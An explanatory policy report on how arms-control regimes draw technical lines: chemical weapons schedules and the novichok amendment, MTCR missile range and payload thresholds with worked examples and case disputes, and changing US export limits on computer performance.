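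Although no schedule mentioned novichoks, the convention already banned them as weapons, because they are toxic chemicals under Article II and murder is not a permitted purpose. A state that held a stock of them as weapons had to declare it, like any other chemical weapon. But a state that made novichoks in a laboratory and described the work as defensive research would have had no duty under the Schedule 1 rules to report it, admit inspectors or stay within the 1-tonne ceiling.

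In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia responded with a longer list, which also included some carbamates, nerve agents of a different chemical type. After objections, the proposals went to the annual conference of all the parties. On 27 November 2019 the conference adopted the Western proposal and a shortened version of the Russian one, both by consensus. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 and were the first additions to the schedules since the convention entered into force.

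Novichok weapons were already illegal before the amendment. The amendment changed what states had to declare and open to inspection, and placed the new entries under the Schedule 1 limits on production and transfer. Canfil's statement that "extending coverage to novichok" required a costly amendment is therefore true of the schedules but not of the ban.

The new entries had a gap too. On 20 August 2020, ten weeks after they took effect, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed novichoks but was not on any schedule. The poisoning was still illegal under the general purpose criterion, which applies whether or not a chemical is listed.

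### Tear gas, sedatives and the police exemption

A ban based on purpose can cover new chemicals, but states can disagree about which purposes it permits. The longest dispute has been over chemicals meant to disable people without killing them.

The convention defines a riot control agent as an unlisted chemical that quickly irritates or disables people, with effects that wear off soon after exposure ends. In 2017 the OPCW's scientific advisers reviewed 60 candidates and found that 17 fitted the definition, including CS tear gas and capsaicin, the irritant in pepper spray. Police may use these agents against rioters, but armies may not use them as a "method of warfare". One reason is that soldiers under attack cannot easily tell tear gas from a deadlier chemical, and may retaliate with one.

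An inspector therefore cannot tell from a canister of CS whether its owner is breaking the rules. States must declare which riot control agents they hold, but not how much. They also disagree about what counts as warfare. The United States has long reserved the right to use tear gas for some defensive purposes in war, such as rescuing downed pilots. In November 2024 the OPCW reported finding CS in samples from a trench on the front line in Ukraine, but did not say who had used it.

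In October 2002, Russian forces ended a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of fentanyl derivatives, which sedate people by acting on the central nervous system. The aerosol killed more than 120 hostages.

The text partly supports both sides of the argument that followed. Because the exemption covers law enforcement "including" riot control, it seems to allow some other police uses of toxic chemicals, the usual example being execution by lethal injection. But the types and quantities still have to suit the purpose, and nobody can control the dose each person in a crowded room inhales. An amount that only sedates a healthy adult may kill a child. Critics also feared that police programmes would let states develop and stockpile chemicals that armies could use.

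In December 2021 the conference of the parties adopted an understanding that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, and Russia and China voted against. The decision does not depend on a list of drugs, so it also covers new sedatives. However, it applies only to aerosols, and doctors and vets can still use the drugs.

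The novichok amendment passed by consensus, with the support of Russia, which had been accused of the Salisbury attack. The decision on sedatives went to a vote, and a group of states dissented, including Russia, which had used sedatives in Moscow. States may find it easier to agree on which molecules to declare than on what their own police are allowed to do.

### Can lists keep up with new chemistry?

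In March 2026 a working group of the OPCW's scientific advisers published its findings on AI in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group warns that thousands of chemicals similar to known warfare agents may be about as lethal but fall outside current controls. It cites an experiment in which researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model, which then generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic, including some related to known warfare agents.

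Turning a predicted molecule into a weapon is still difficult. The advisers note that making a warfare agent has so far required practical experience, specialised equipment and access to the right ingredients. But they expect AI planning tools to reduce the need for expertise, and remotely operated laboratories to let people run experiments without handling chemicals themselves. Authorities that watch for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment may then miss some of this work.

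Adding chemicals one at a time cannot match this pace. The first amendment came only after a poisoning and more than a year of diplomacy, and it added four entries. Listing broader families would cover more chemicals, but a family wide enough to include every dangerous relative of a nerve agent might also include pesticides and medicines. The schedules are also public, so anyone can learn from a new entry which obscure chemical governments are worried about.

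The advisers recommend using AI to map the chemicals around known agents, predict their properties, and look for ways to make warfare agents from unlisted ingredients. They hope this will reveal "blind spots" in verification. They also want the OPCW to list warning signs of misuse, such as someone working on new relatives of toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. These signs depend on what someone is doing, so they could apply to a chemical that no schedule covers.

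Longer schedules would also mean more declarations, and the OPCW already struggles with the ones it receives. About 90 states submit them, nearly a third in non-standard formats, some handwritten, and staff have to enter the data manually. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. The advisers found that the OPCW lacks the structured data it needs to spot anomalies and trends. They suggest that AI could help, for example by finding cases where one state's declared exports do not match another's imports.

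AI may help most with identifying unlisted weapons. Chemists usually identify an unknown substance by comparing its spectrum, a kind of chemical fingerprint, with a library of known ones. This doesn't work if the library has no match. AI models can now predict the spectra of chemicals that nobody has made, so analysts could compare a sample with millions more spectra.

Inspectors would still need to get to the right place. Their routine visits are to declared sites, which would not include a secret laboratory. The convention lets any party request a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another party's territory, but no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

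## Missile limits set by range and payload

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has no inspectors, so an official deciding on an export licence uses the missile's specifications and government intelligence to judge whether it could carry a nuclear weapon. Since 1987, members have based this judgement on range and payload, and they worry most about missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres.

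### Where the two numbers came from

In November 1982 the Reagan administration adopted a policy of hindering the spread of foreign missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons". Officials then had to decide which missiles fit that description. Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, later described how they decided, in a passage reprinted in *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

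A Pentagon working group tentatively chose limits for payload, range and accuracy on 3 June 1983. It set the payload limit at 500 kilograms, relying on a staff member at the Livermore weapons laboratory who estimated that the lightest nuclear payload the countries of concern were likely to develop in the medium term would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. It based the range limit on Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread. An army there would need a range of about 300 kilometres to keep its launchers well behind the front and still hit targets well beyond it.

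The accuracy limit was a typical miss of 10 kilometres, because a larger miss would significantly reduce the damage from a 20-kiloton bomb aimed at a spread-out city. Negotiators left accuracy out of the final test for complete missiles, but it would have excluded very few of them anyway. Even the Scud-B, a fairly crude Soviet missile, had a typical miss of 450 to 1,000 metres, according to Wright and Kadyshev (1994) in *An Analysis of the North Korean Nodong Missile*.

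The payload limit can become outdated because warheads get lighter as designers gain experience, whereas the distances in Korea behind the range limit are fixed. The regime still uses the payload figure based on the Livermore estimate, which looked ahead only to the medium term from 1983.

The threshold also suited the missile proliferation problem of 1987. According to CSIS, the Scud was the only complete ballistic missile above the threshold that had spread widely by then. A Scud-B can carry about a tonne for about 300 kilometres.

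### Category I and Category II

The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) is an 82-page list of everything the regime controls, divided into two categories. The rules for each category are in a separate set of guidelines.

| | Category I | Category II |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete systems | Rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km | Other rockets and drones with a range of 300 km or more, and some spraying drones |
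| Parts and materials | Major subsystems, such as rocket stages, large engines and guidance sets | Propellants, smaller components, test equipment and other goods, many with civilian uses |
| Licensing rule | A "strong presumption to deny", whatever the purpose | Case-by-case review |
| Factories | No exports of production facilities "until further notice" | Case-by-case review |

"Rockets" includes space launchers, because a launcher with a warhead and different guidance software is a ballistic missile. "Drones" includes cruise missiles. The regime exempts crewed aircraft, although many can carry a nuclear bomb.

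Limits on parts stop a buyer from getting a missile in pieces. The annex's Category I limit for rocket engines is a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) of 1.1 million newton-seconds. Wright and Kadyshev's model of the Scud produces 129,000 newtons of thrust for 70 seconds, or about 9 million newton-seconds. An exporter who ships only the Scud's engine therefore faces the same presumption of denial as one who ships the whole missile.

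### A lighter warhead flies farther

A missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, because the same engine and fuel bring it to a higher speed. A manufacturer could therefore make a missile appear to stay under the 300-kilometre limit by quoting its range with a heavy warhead.

The rocket equation shows how large the effect is. Fetter (1990), in *A Ballistic Missile Primer*, gives it for a single-stage rocket as

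speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass at lift-off ÷ mass when the fuel runs out)

In Wright and Kadyshev's model, a Scud-B weighs 1,385 kilograms empty and carries 4,000 kilograms of propellant, and its exhaust speed works out at 2.26 kilometres a second. With a 1,000-kilogram warhead, it gains

2.26 × ln(6,385 ÷ 2,385) ≈ 2.22 km/s

and with a 500-kilogram warhead

2.26 × ln(5,885 ÷ 1,885) ≈ 2.57 km/s.

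Gravity and air resistance take away part of this speed. Fetter treats the loss as roughly the same for any payload. He also gives an approximation for short-range missiles on their best trajectory:

range ≈ (final speed)² ÷ g + 2 × (altitude when the fuel runs out)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 0.00981 km/s², and a Scud's fuel runs out at an altitude of about 30 kilometres. To fly 300 kilometres, it needs a final speed of 1.53 km/s, so it must lose about 0.69 km/s on the way up. With the lighter warhead, the final speed is 2.57 − 0.69 = 1.88 km/s, which gives

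range ≈ 1.88² ÷ 0.00981 + 60 ≈ 420 km.

Halving a Scud's warhead increases its range by 120 kilometres, or 40 percent. Suppose a Scud with a weaker engine is advertised as carrying a tonne 215 kilometres. With the same percentage gain, it could carry half a tonne 300 kilometres, which puts it in Category I.

The annex therefore tells governments to take account of "the ability to trade off 'range' and 'payload'". The regime's handbook, which the US government produces, warns that a missile's inherent capability may differ significantly from its maker's specifications (MTCR, 2017). Its example is a space launcher sold for putting small satellites into orbit. The satellites may weigh well under 500 kilograms, but the same rocket could carry a heavier load several hundred kilometres.

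Iraq traded payload for range in the 1980s. According to a U.S. Department of Defense table, its Al Hussein missile, a modified Scud, had half the Scud-B's warhead weight and a range of 600 kilometres, at least twice the Scud-B's. The range was well beyond 420 kilometres because Iraq also lengthened the tanks to hold 25 percent more propellant. Breaking Defense (2025) lists a lighter airframe as another way to extend a Scud's range.

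Fetter notes that fitting a missile with a lighter warhead exposes it to more stress and heat and moves its centre of mass, which affects its stability. In the 1991 Gulf War, Al Hussein missiles often broke up on the way down, which made them less accurate. The trade-off rule doesn't specify how much rebuilding an official should assume a buyer will do. Swapping the warhead plainly counts, and the handbook also mentions changing the amount of propellant, but a buyer willing to redesign enough of a missile can eventually make a different one.

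### Chemical and biological warheads

The 500-kilogram figure was based on nuclear warheads, and chemical or biological warheads can be much lighter. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had designed chemical or biological warheads for several of its missiles. *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) explains how the regime's members responded in 1992 and 1993.

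Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime extended its purpose from nuclear weapons to all weapons of mass destruction. They added an entry to Category II, Item 19, for complete missiles that can fly 300 kilometres, regardless of payload. They also applied the presumption of denial to any missile, listed or not, if a government judges that the buyer intends to use it to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

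The last change resembles the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, since it uses intent to cover cases outside the numerical limits. But under the MTCR the exporting government alone judges the buyer's intentions, whereas the convention makes each state answer to other parties for what it holds.

Item 19 now also covers some drones that can spray more than 20 litres of liquid or powder, whatever their range. A crop duster can be covered if it can navigate by itself or if its operator can fly it out of sight. The exemption for model aircraft covers only those specially designed for recreation or competition.

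### How to measure a range

In the late 1990s Britain and France agreed to sell the United Arab Emirates a cruise missile called Black Shaheen, a version of their Storm Shadow. They calculated its range at sea level and got less than 300 kilometres. The United States calculated it at altitude, where thinner air causes less drag, and got more than 400. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020), the United States considered the sale a violation, and MTCR members standardised the calculation in 2002.

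Range now means the farthest a system can travel in stable flight, measured along the Earth's surface, with full tanks and no wind. For a rocket, officials assume the trajectory that takes it farthest. For a drone or cruise missile, they assume a one-way trip at the most fuel-efficient speed and altitude, which is essentially the American method. They ignore operating restrictions and the reach of the radio link, so a drone whose operator loses contact after 200 kilometres can still have a range of 2,000 kilometres.

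Payload also has a definition, because a seller could otherwise understate it by reclassifying parts. It includes everything the vehicle carries that does not keep the vehicle flying, such as fuses, decoys and any removable frame that holds the warhead.

Manufacturers still design missiles to stay within the limits, as chip companies later did with export rules for AI processors. Russia advertises the Iskander-E, the export version of its Iskander ballistic missile, with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms. India and Russia gave their BrahMos cruise missile an official range of 290 kilometres. After India joined the regime in 2016, they developed a version that flies more than 400 kilometres, since the guidelines restrict exports and not what members build for themselves.

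If the Iskander-E's advertised figures are accurate, it falls outside Category I, because it would fly slightly less than 280 kilometres with 500 kilograms. But if it trades payload for range at about the same rate as the Scud, removing 80 kilograms would extend its range past 300 kilometres and put it in Category II. The trade-off rule makes it harder for a missile to stay out of both categories than its advertised figures suggest, provided that officials know its real performance.

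In the early 1990s, Western analysts credited China's M-11 missile with a range of about 280 kilometres when carrying an 800-kilogram warhead. The United States objected to its transfer to Pakistan because it could fly farther with a 500-kilogram warhead. In October 1994 China, a supplier outside the regime, conceded in a joint statement with the United States that a missile should be judged by its inherent capability.

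### When drones counted as missiles

The definition of a missile included drones from the start, but in 1987 few drones could carry half a tonne. By the 2010s, large surveillance drones could easily carry that much and fly for a day or more. The American Reaper and Global Hawk both fell into Category I, so their export was subject to a presumption of denial that did not apply to piloted fighters.

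In March 2018 the United States proposed treating drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, other than cruise missiles, as Category II. The change needed every member's consent, which two years of talks failed to secure. Christopher Ford, then the assistant secretary of state in charge of non-proliferation, recounts the talks in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) and blames "foot-dragging by some" members for the failure. On 24 July 2020 the United States adopted the change as national policy instead.

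Ford argued that the 1987 limits now covered aircraft that posed no real nuclear threat. While members refused to sell them, he wrote, suppliers outside the regime took the market and asked fewer questions about the buyers. He also argued that the policy was consistent with the guidelines, because they set a presumption against such sales rather than a ban, and the United States was only specifying when that presumption could be overcome.

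The speed limit had some technical basis. The handbook says that most drones other than cruise missiles fly at 360 to 640 kilometres an hour, while cruise missiles typically fly at high subsonic speeds, up to about 900. A limit of 800 separates many cruise missiles from most other drones. But speed affects how easily air defences can shoot a drone down, not whether it can carry a bomb. The handbook also notes that users have converted drones to carry warheads, which in effect makes them cruise missiles.

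The Biden administration kept this policy, and in January 2025 it gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports to certain partners. That September the second Trump administration loosened the policy further. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* says the State Department now reviews drone exports much as it reviews exports of piloted fighters. Reuters (2025) reported that this would let the United States sidestep the regime and sell more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers to Saudi Arabia.

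Tom Karako, who wrote the CSIS paper, welcomed the change but called it "wholly insufficient" because it left missiles under the presumption of denial. He argues that American refusals encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build up their own industries and gave China an opening. He points out that Ukraine was flying Turkish drones, not American ones, in February 2022. He would replace the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for close allies.

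Others have doubts about the method or the aim. The Washington Institute (2025), a think tank that works on the Middle East, supported the reinterpretation but noted that the US government had not said clearly which drones it would sell, or to whom. Spector's earlier defence of the regime is more relevant to Karako's larger proposal. He says the regime's standards helped end missile programmes in Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and elsewhere, as did changes of government and the end of the Cold War. Most states still have no Category I missiles.

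Ford's argument also doesn't support the 2025 policy. He defended an exception for slow drones and promised that cruise missiles and advanced combat drones would stay under the presumption of denial. The new policy compares drones with fighters, which are fast and can carry nuclear bombs. The comparison does expose an old inconsistency, since the regime never had a technical reason for exempting piloted aircraft. But if one member can decide alone to treat a drone as an aircraft, another can do the same with a cruise missile.

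In July 2026 the MTCR website still listed drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres among the systems the MTCR aims to restrict, although the United States now largely ignores that category for its own drones. In August, CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026) reported that the United States wanted to increase its drone exports.

China's export controls use flight time instead of range. The updated rules, in force since 18 November 2026, cover drones that can stay in the air for three hours, according to Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour travels 300 kilometres in that time. Endurance is easy to test, but the limit is looser for faster drones because they travel farther in three hours. The new rules also cover drones with large spraying systems, as Item 19 does.

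### Iraq's Al Samoud 2

Exporters can settle a doubtful case by refusing to sell. A limit on which missiles a state may possess is harder to apply, because someone has to establish what each missile can do. After the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 barred Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range over 150 kilometres but did not specify a payload.

In late 2002 Iraq declared a missile called the Al Samoud 2 to UNMOVIC, the UN inspection commission, and handed over its flight test data. The missile had exceeded the UN limit of 150 kilometres in 13 of 40 tests, with a longest flight of 183 kilometres, according to *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits*. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq said the finished version would stay within the limit (Fox News).

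The missile's design was evidence against Iraq. UNMOVIC (2003) reported that Iraqi engineers had widened the missile from 500 to 760 millimetres and imported about 380 engines made for anti-aircraft missiles. For a given length, the fuel a missile can hold grows with the square of its diameter, so the wider one could hold (760 ÷ 500)² ≈ 2.3 times as much. UN inspectors had foreseen this in 1994, when they told Iraq to keep its missiles narrower than 600 millimetres, a limit that anyone can check with a tape measure.

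In February experts from seven countries, including the United States, Russia, China and France, met in New York. They had four computer simulations, each by specialists from a different country and all using data Iraq had declared. According to a letter from Blix that the columnist Rich Galen reprinted, the panel reached its conclusions unanimously. Both versions of the missile could fly more than 150 kilometres, so the resolution prohibited them. The panel wanted more information on a second missile, the Al Fatah, before deciding.

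A missile flies farther with a lighter payload, so a range limit that specifies no payload leaves room to argue about which range counts. The Washington Institute cites an estimate that an improved version of the older, narrower Al Samoud would fly 230 kilometres with 300 kilograms and 300 kilometres with 200. The experts did not need to resolve this question for the Al Samoud 2 because it had already exceeded the limit in tests.

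Inspectors began supervising the destruction of the missiles on 1 March, less than five weeks after Blix had raised the matter in the Council. Iraq's declarations and the inspection body's authority to decide made this speed possible. The work was unfinished when the inspectors left and the American-led invasion began later that month. The experts had already settled the missile's range, so the invasion was not a response to uncertainty about it.

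### Russia's 9M729

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance it had flown in a test, and a new cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel, even if it had never flown that far.

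In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said publicly in November 2018 that Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres. The treaty allowed such tests for weapons meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher, but to a range below 500 kilometres. Each kind of test could look legal by itself, but together, he said, they let Russia develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

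Russia denied this. In January 2019 it showed foreign officers and journalists a launcher and a canister, and said that the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. It said this was 10 kilometres less than the range of the older 9M728 because the new missile carried a heavier warhead on the same amount of fuel. The explanation was physically possible and relied on the same trade-off that the MTCR warns exporters about. But visitors could not tell the size of the fuel tank from a closed canister. The United States stayed away, saying that a static display could not prove a missile's range.

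The United States had published neither its flight data nor its proof that both series of tests used the same missile, presumably to protect its sources. NATO governments, which had seen more of the intelligence, accepted the American conclusion. Outsiders had to choose between two governments' statements. On-site inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, and the treaty had no equivalent of UNMOVIC to collect the design data and reach a finding. The dispute over the missile's range was still unresolved when the United States withdrew in August 2019.

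More direct evidence came after the treaty ended. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and a Ukrainian military source told reporters that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If that distance is right, the missile flew more than twice as far as Russia had said it could. Ukraine is a party to the war, but a launch site and an impact point are much easier to check than a fuel tank in a sealed canister.

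## Export limits on computer performance

When the United States and its allies limited computer exports by speed, they had to keep raising the limit because computers get faster every year. In 2006 they also replaced the formula they used to measure speed. By contrast, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has kept the same range and payload figures for almost forty years.

### Why speed stood in for military use

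During the Cold War, Western governments used a committee called CoCom to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, also agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries.

McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, list the military uses that worried officials, including designing and testing weapons, modelling battles, making and breaking codes, and handling intelligence. Nuclear weapons concerned them most. A state that has already tested nuclear weapons can simulate further explosions on a fast computer, which lets it improve its warheads with fewer tests and hide its progress.

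Computing speed was only loosely related to these uses. A nuclear simulation also needs computer codes and data from real explosions, which few states have. Much weapons work needs little computing speed. The designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules, and American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer about a quarter as fast as chips mass-produced a few years later.

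Speed was easy to apply as a test. Before the 1990s only a few supercomputers existed, American firms made almost all of them, and ordinary computers were much slower. A manufacturer could also calculate a computer's theoretical speed from its specifications. Actual speed depends on the program and operating system, and the exporter may not know which ones the customer will use.

### How the first formula worked

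In 1991 the US Commerce Department began using a formula called composite theoretical performance (CTP), whose unit is millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), has published the full method.

The calculation starts with the peak rate at which each processing unit can do arithmetic or logic. Since an operation on a long number does more work than one on a short number, the exporter multiplies the rate by

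length adjustment = 1/3 + (length of the number in bits ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation therefore counts in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. The exporter calculates this weighted rate for every word length the unit can handle and keeps the highest result. A chip that can perform 1,000 million 64-bit operations a second, or 4,000 million 16-bit ones, gets 1,000 MTOPS for the 64-bit operations and 2,000 for the 16-bit ones, so its rating is 2,000.

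Processors that work together lose time exchanging data, so each one after the fastest counts for less. If they share a memory,

CTP = fastest processor + 0.75 × (sum of the others)

Eight of these chips would score 2,000 × (1 + 7 × 0.75) = 12,500 MTOPS. For processors without a shared memory, the weight falls in steps from 0.75 to 0.30 as their number grows, and slow connections can reduce it further.

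### From 195 to 190,000

From 1996 the American limit depended on the buyer's country. Close allies such as Japan and the countries of Western Europe were in tier 1 and needed no licence. Tier 2 covered countries where officials saw some risk, including those in South America and South-East Asia. Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing.

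The table gives the speed above which an exporter needed a licence, in MTOPS unless marked otherwise.

| Announced | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 (no tiers yet) | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 (no tiers yet) | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
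| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | Merged with tier 1 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | – | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | – | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new unit) |

Between January 1996 and March 2002, when the last MTOPS level took effect, the strictest tier 3 limit rose from 2,000 to 190,000. That is a factor of 95, or 6.57 doublings, in 74 months:

doubling time = 74 ÷ 6.57 ≈ 11 months

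Starting from the civilian limit of 7,000 gives a doubling time of between 15 and 16 months.

Faster chips explain only part of this. Officials set the August 2000 level just above the 26,000 MTOPS they expected from an eight-processor machine. The 2002 level matched a popular server with 32 processors. If the processors in each machine shared a memory, the formula implies about 4,200 MTOPS per chip in 2000 and 7,800 in 2002. By that estimate, chip speed had less than doubled, while officials were willing to treat a server with four times as many chips as ordinary.

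Until August 2000 the tier 3 limits also depended on knowing who would use a machine. Russia reportedly evaded the licensing rules to get 16 IBM computers for Arzamas-16, the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. After two years of talks, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a weapons research institute of the Chinese army, which later returned it. By January 2002, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, American officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers, some of which were by then too slow to need a licence.

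### Ordinary machines in a cluster

The licensing limit applied to each machine separately, so buyers could exceed it by linking slower machines together after delivery. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO (then the General Accounting Office), found the whole system "ineffective" for this reason. Engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit of 28,000. The report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

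It did not take exotic hardware to get that far. Suppose a laboratory buys 64 personal computers rated at 1,500 MTOPS each and connects them with reasonably fast links. With the formula's discounts for machines that do not share a memory, they score

1,500 × (1 + 31 × 0.75 + 32 × 0.60) ≈ 65,000 MTOPS

None of the 64 would have needed a licence even under the strictest limit of 1996.

A cluster can only partly replace a supercomputer. Analysts at the Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that commercial clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines, though linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. Officials at Los Alamos said that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. This extra work mattered less in countries with plenty of skilled,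 inexpensive labour.

Some problems are also hard to split among many computers. For those, a limit on single fast machines might still have denied a buyer something useful. The president's August 2000 report to Congress made this point but did not identify the problems, so nobody outside the government could judge how much protection the limit still gave.

Commerce's technical advisers had considered three replacements for MTOPS, none of which dealt with clusters. The first was a count of processors, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. The second was a Japanese measure based on power consumption, which could give two equally fast computers different scores because one had a bigger case. The third was a standard benchmark program, but changing the operating system would change the result, and some industry representatives expected designers to find ways around any benchmark.

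Controlling the connections between computers looked no easier. Companies around the world made networking equipment, and some of the software for running a cluster was free for anyone to download.

### Security needs or market availability

A law passed in 1997 required the president to send Congress a report justifying each higher limit. The report had to cover the availability of such computers abroad, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on American security.

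GAO found that the report of August 2000 met these requirements poorly. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 military applications run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and the president's report mentioned 22. Forty-seven of the 172 had run on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the president was releasing to civilian buyers. The report did not assess what would happen if China or Russia ran any of these applications. The new limit came instead from manufacturers' forecasts of what they would be mass-producing within six months.

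Officials were fairly open about this approach. In the Federal Register (2002), the Commerce Department justified another set of increases by citing "rapid technological advances and controllability factors". But McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that neither law nor regulation defined "controllable" or "widely available".

The Defense Department replied to GAO that military uses of computing were "almost ubiquitous" and that many could run on almost any computer. The study behind the list of 172 also warned against treating its entries as minimum requirements. Running a program on a machine of a given speed did not prove that a slower machine would fail or that every faster one would succeed.

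GAO was right that the administration had skipped an analysis the law required, but the analysis would probably not have saved the limit. A threshold based on military need might have had to be set at a few hundred MTOPS, since a 958-MTOPS computer had been enough to design the F-22. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. An export limit on speed can work only while the computers anyone can buy freely are slower than the ones worth denying to a rival, and by then this was no longer true for most military uses.

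Some concluded that the controls should end. President Clinton said so in January 2001, citing the lack of a meaningful standard, but kept the limits because the law required them. That year, CSIS called for abolishing computer controls, arguing that neither MTOPS nor any other single measure could describe a system's performance. Defenders of MTOPS replied that an imperfect measure was better than none, because it gave exporters and officials a common way to classify any machine.

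Manufacturers argued that the controls shifted sales to foreign competitors, which would then have more money for research. The sums involved in China were modest. In 2004 the United States exported $780 million of computers and components to China, and licence applications for exporting computer equipment, software and technology there came to about $35 million.

### Weighted teraflops

In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to replace CTP with a new formula, adjusted peak performance (APP). The United States adopted it in April 2006. APP is measured in weighted teraflops (WT). One WT is a trillion weighted operations a second.

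The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that CTP overrated cheap, widely sold processors relative to vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once. Vector machines were expensive, few companies made them, and they were especially good at some of the scientific calculations that matter for weapons. CTP also counted operations on short numbers, which cheap chips could by then do very quickly because manufacturers had added instructions for sound and video. According to the bureau, counting these operations overstated the chips' scientific usefulness by up to a factor of two, as with the chip rated at 2,000 MTOPS instead of 1,000.

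APP counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, in the format that scientific programs use. For each processor, the exporter works out

weight × operations per cycle × cycles per second

and adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The bureau called the lower weight a rough approximation of how the two types compared across a range of programs.

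Take a computer with 160 ordinary processors that share a memory. Each runs at 1.6 billion cycles a second and completes four operations per cycle, which makes 6.4 billion operations a second, or 0.0064 teraflops. Together they reach a peak of 160 × 0.0064 = 1.024 teraflops, and

APP = 0.3 × 1.024 ≈ 0.31 WT

This score is well below the 2006 limit of 0.75 WT, so most countries could buy the machine without a licence. A vector computer with the same peak speed would score 0.9 × 1.024 ≈ 0.92 WT and need a licence for export to a tier 3 country. An ordinary machine reached the limit at a peak of 2.5 teraflops, and a vector machine reached it at 0.83 teraflops.

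The definition of "vector" matters a great deal because vector processors are given three times the weight of other processors. The rule requires a vector processor to have at least eight registers (small, fast stores inside the chip) that each hold at least 64 numbers. Read literally, it assigns the lower weight to a chip whose registers each hold 63.

The new formula was easier to calculate and removed the credit for short numbers, but it did not solve the problem of clusters. Exporters do not calculate an APP for computers that a buyer links through a local network or software, so the 64 personal computers would still count as 64 separate small machines. The bureau instead took clusters into account when it chose the limit, setting it at 0.75 WT partly because Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers.

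The new limit of 0.75 WT released most of the computers that the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS had still covered. Every computer at or below the old limit was also below the new one, and so were some faster computers. The bureau expected licence applications for such computers to fall by 90 percent, or six applications, over the next six months. This implies that by 2006 the old limit was affecting only about seven proposed sales every six months.

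### An outdated number and an outdated formula

The limit stayed at 0.75 WT for about five years. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised it in 2011, to match a level that Wassenaar's members had agreed in December 2009, and raised it again in 2012, 2014 and 2016. In 2018 it rose from 16 to 29 WT, which the trade newsletter WTTL (2018) described as part of an annual practice. It is now 70 WT, according to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Category 4*, a control list that uses the same formula and was last revised in July 2025.

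If the present level dates from 2023, when Hong Kong and the United States amended their computer entries, the limit rose 93-fold in 17 years, doubling about every two and a half years. That is much slower than in the MTOPS period. The reasoning has changed little. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) raised a related limit, on software and technology for making computers, from 15 to 24 WT because some processors had built-in connections that let them work in groups of up to eight.

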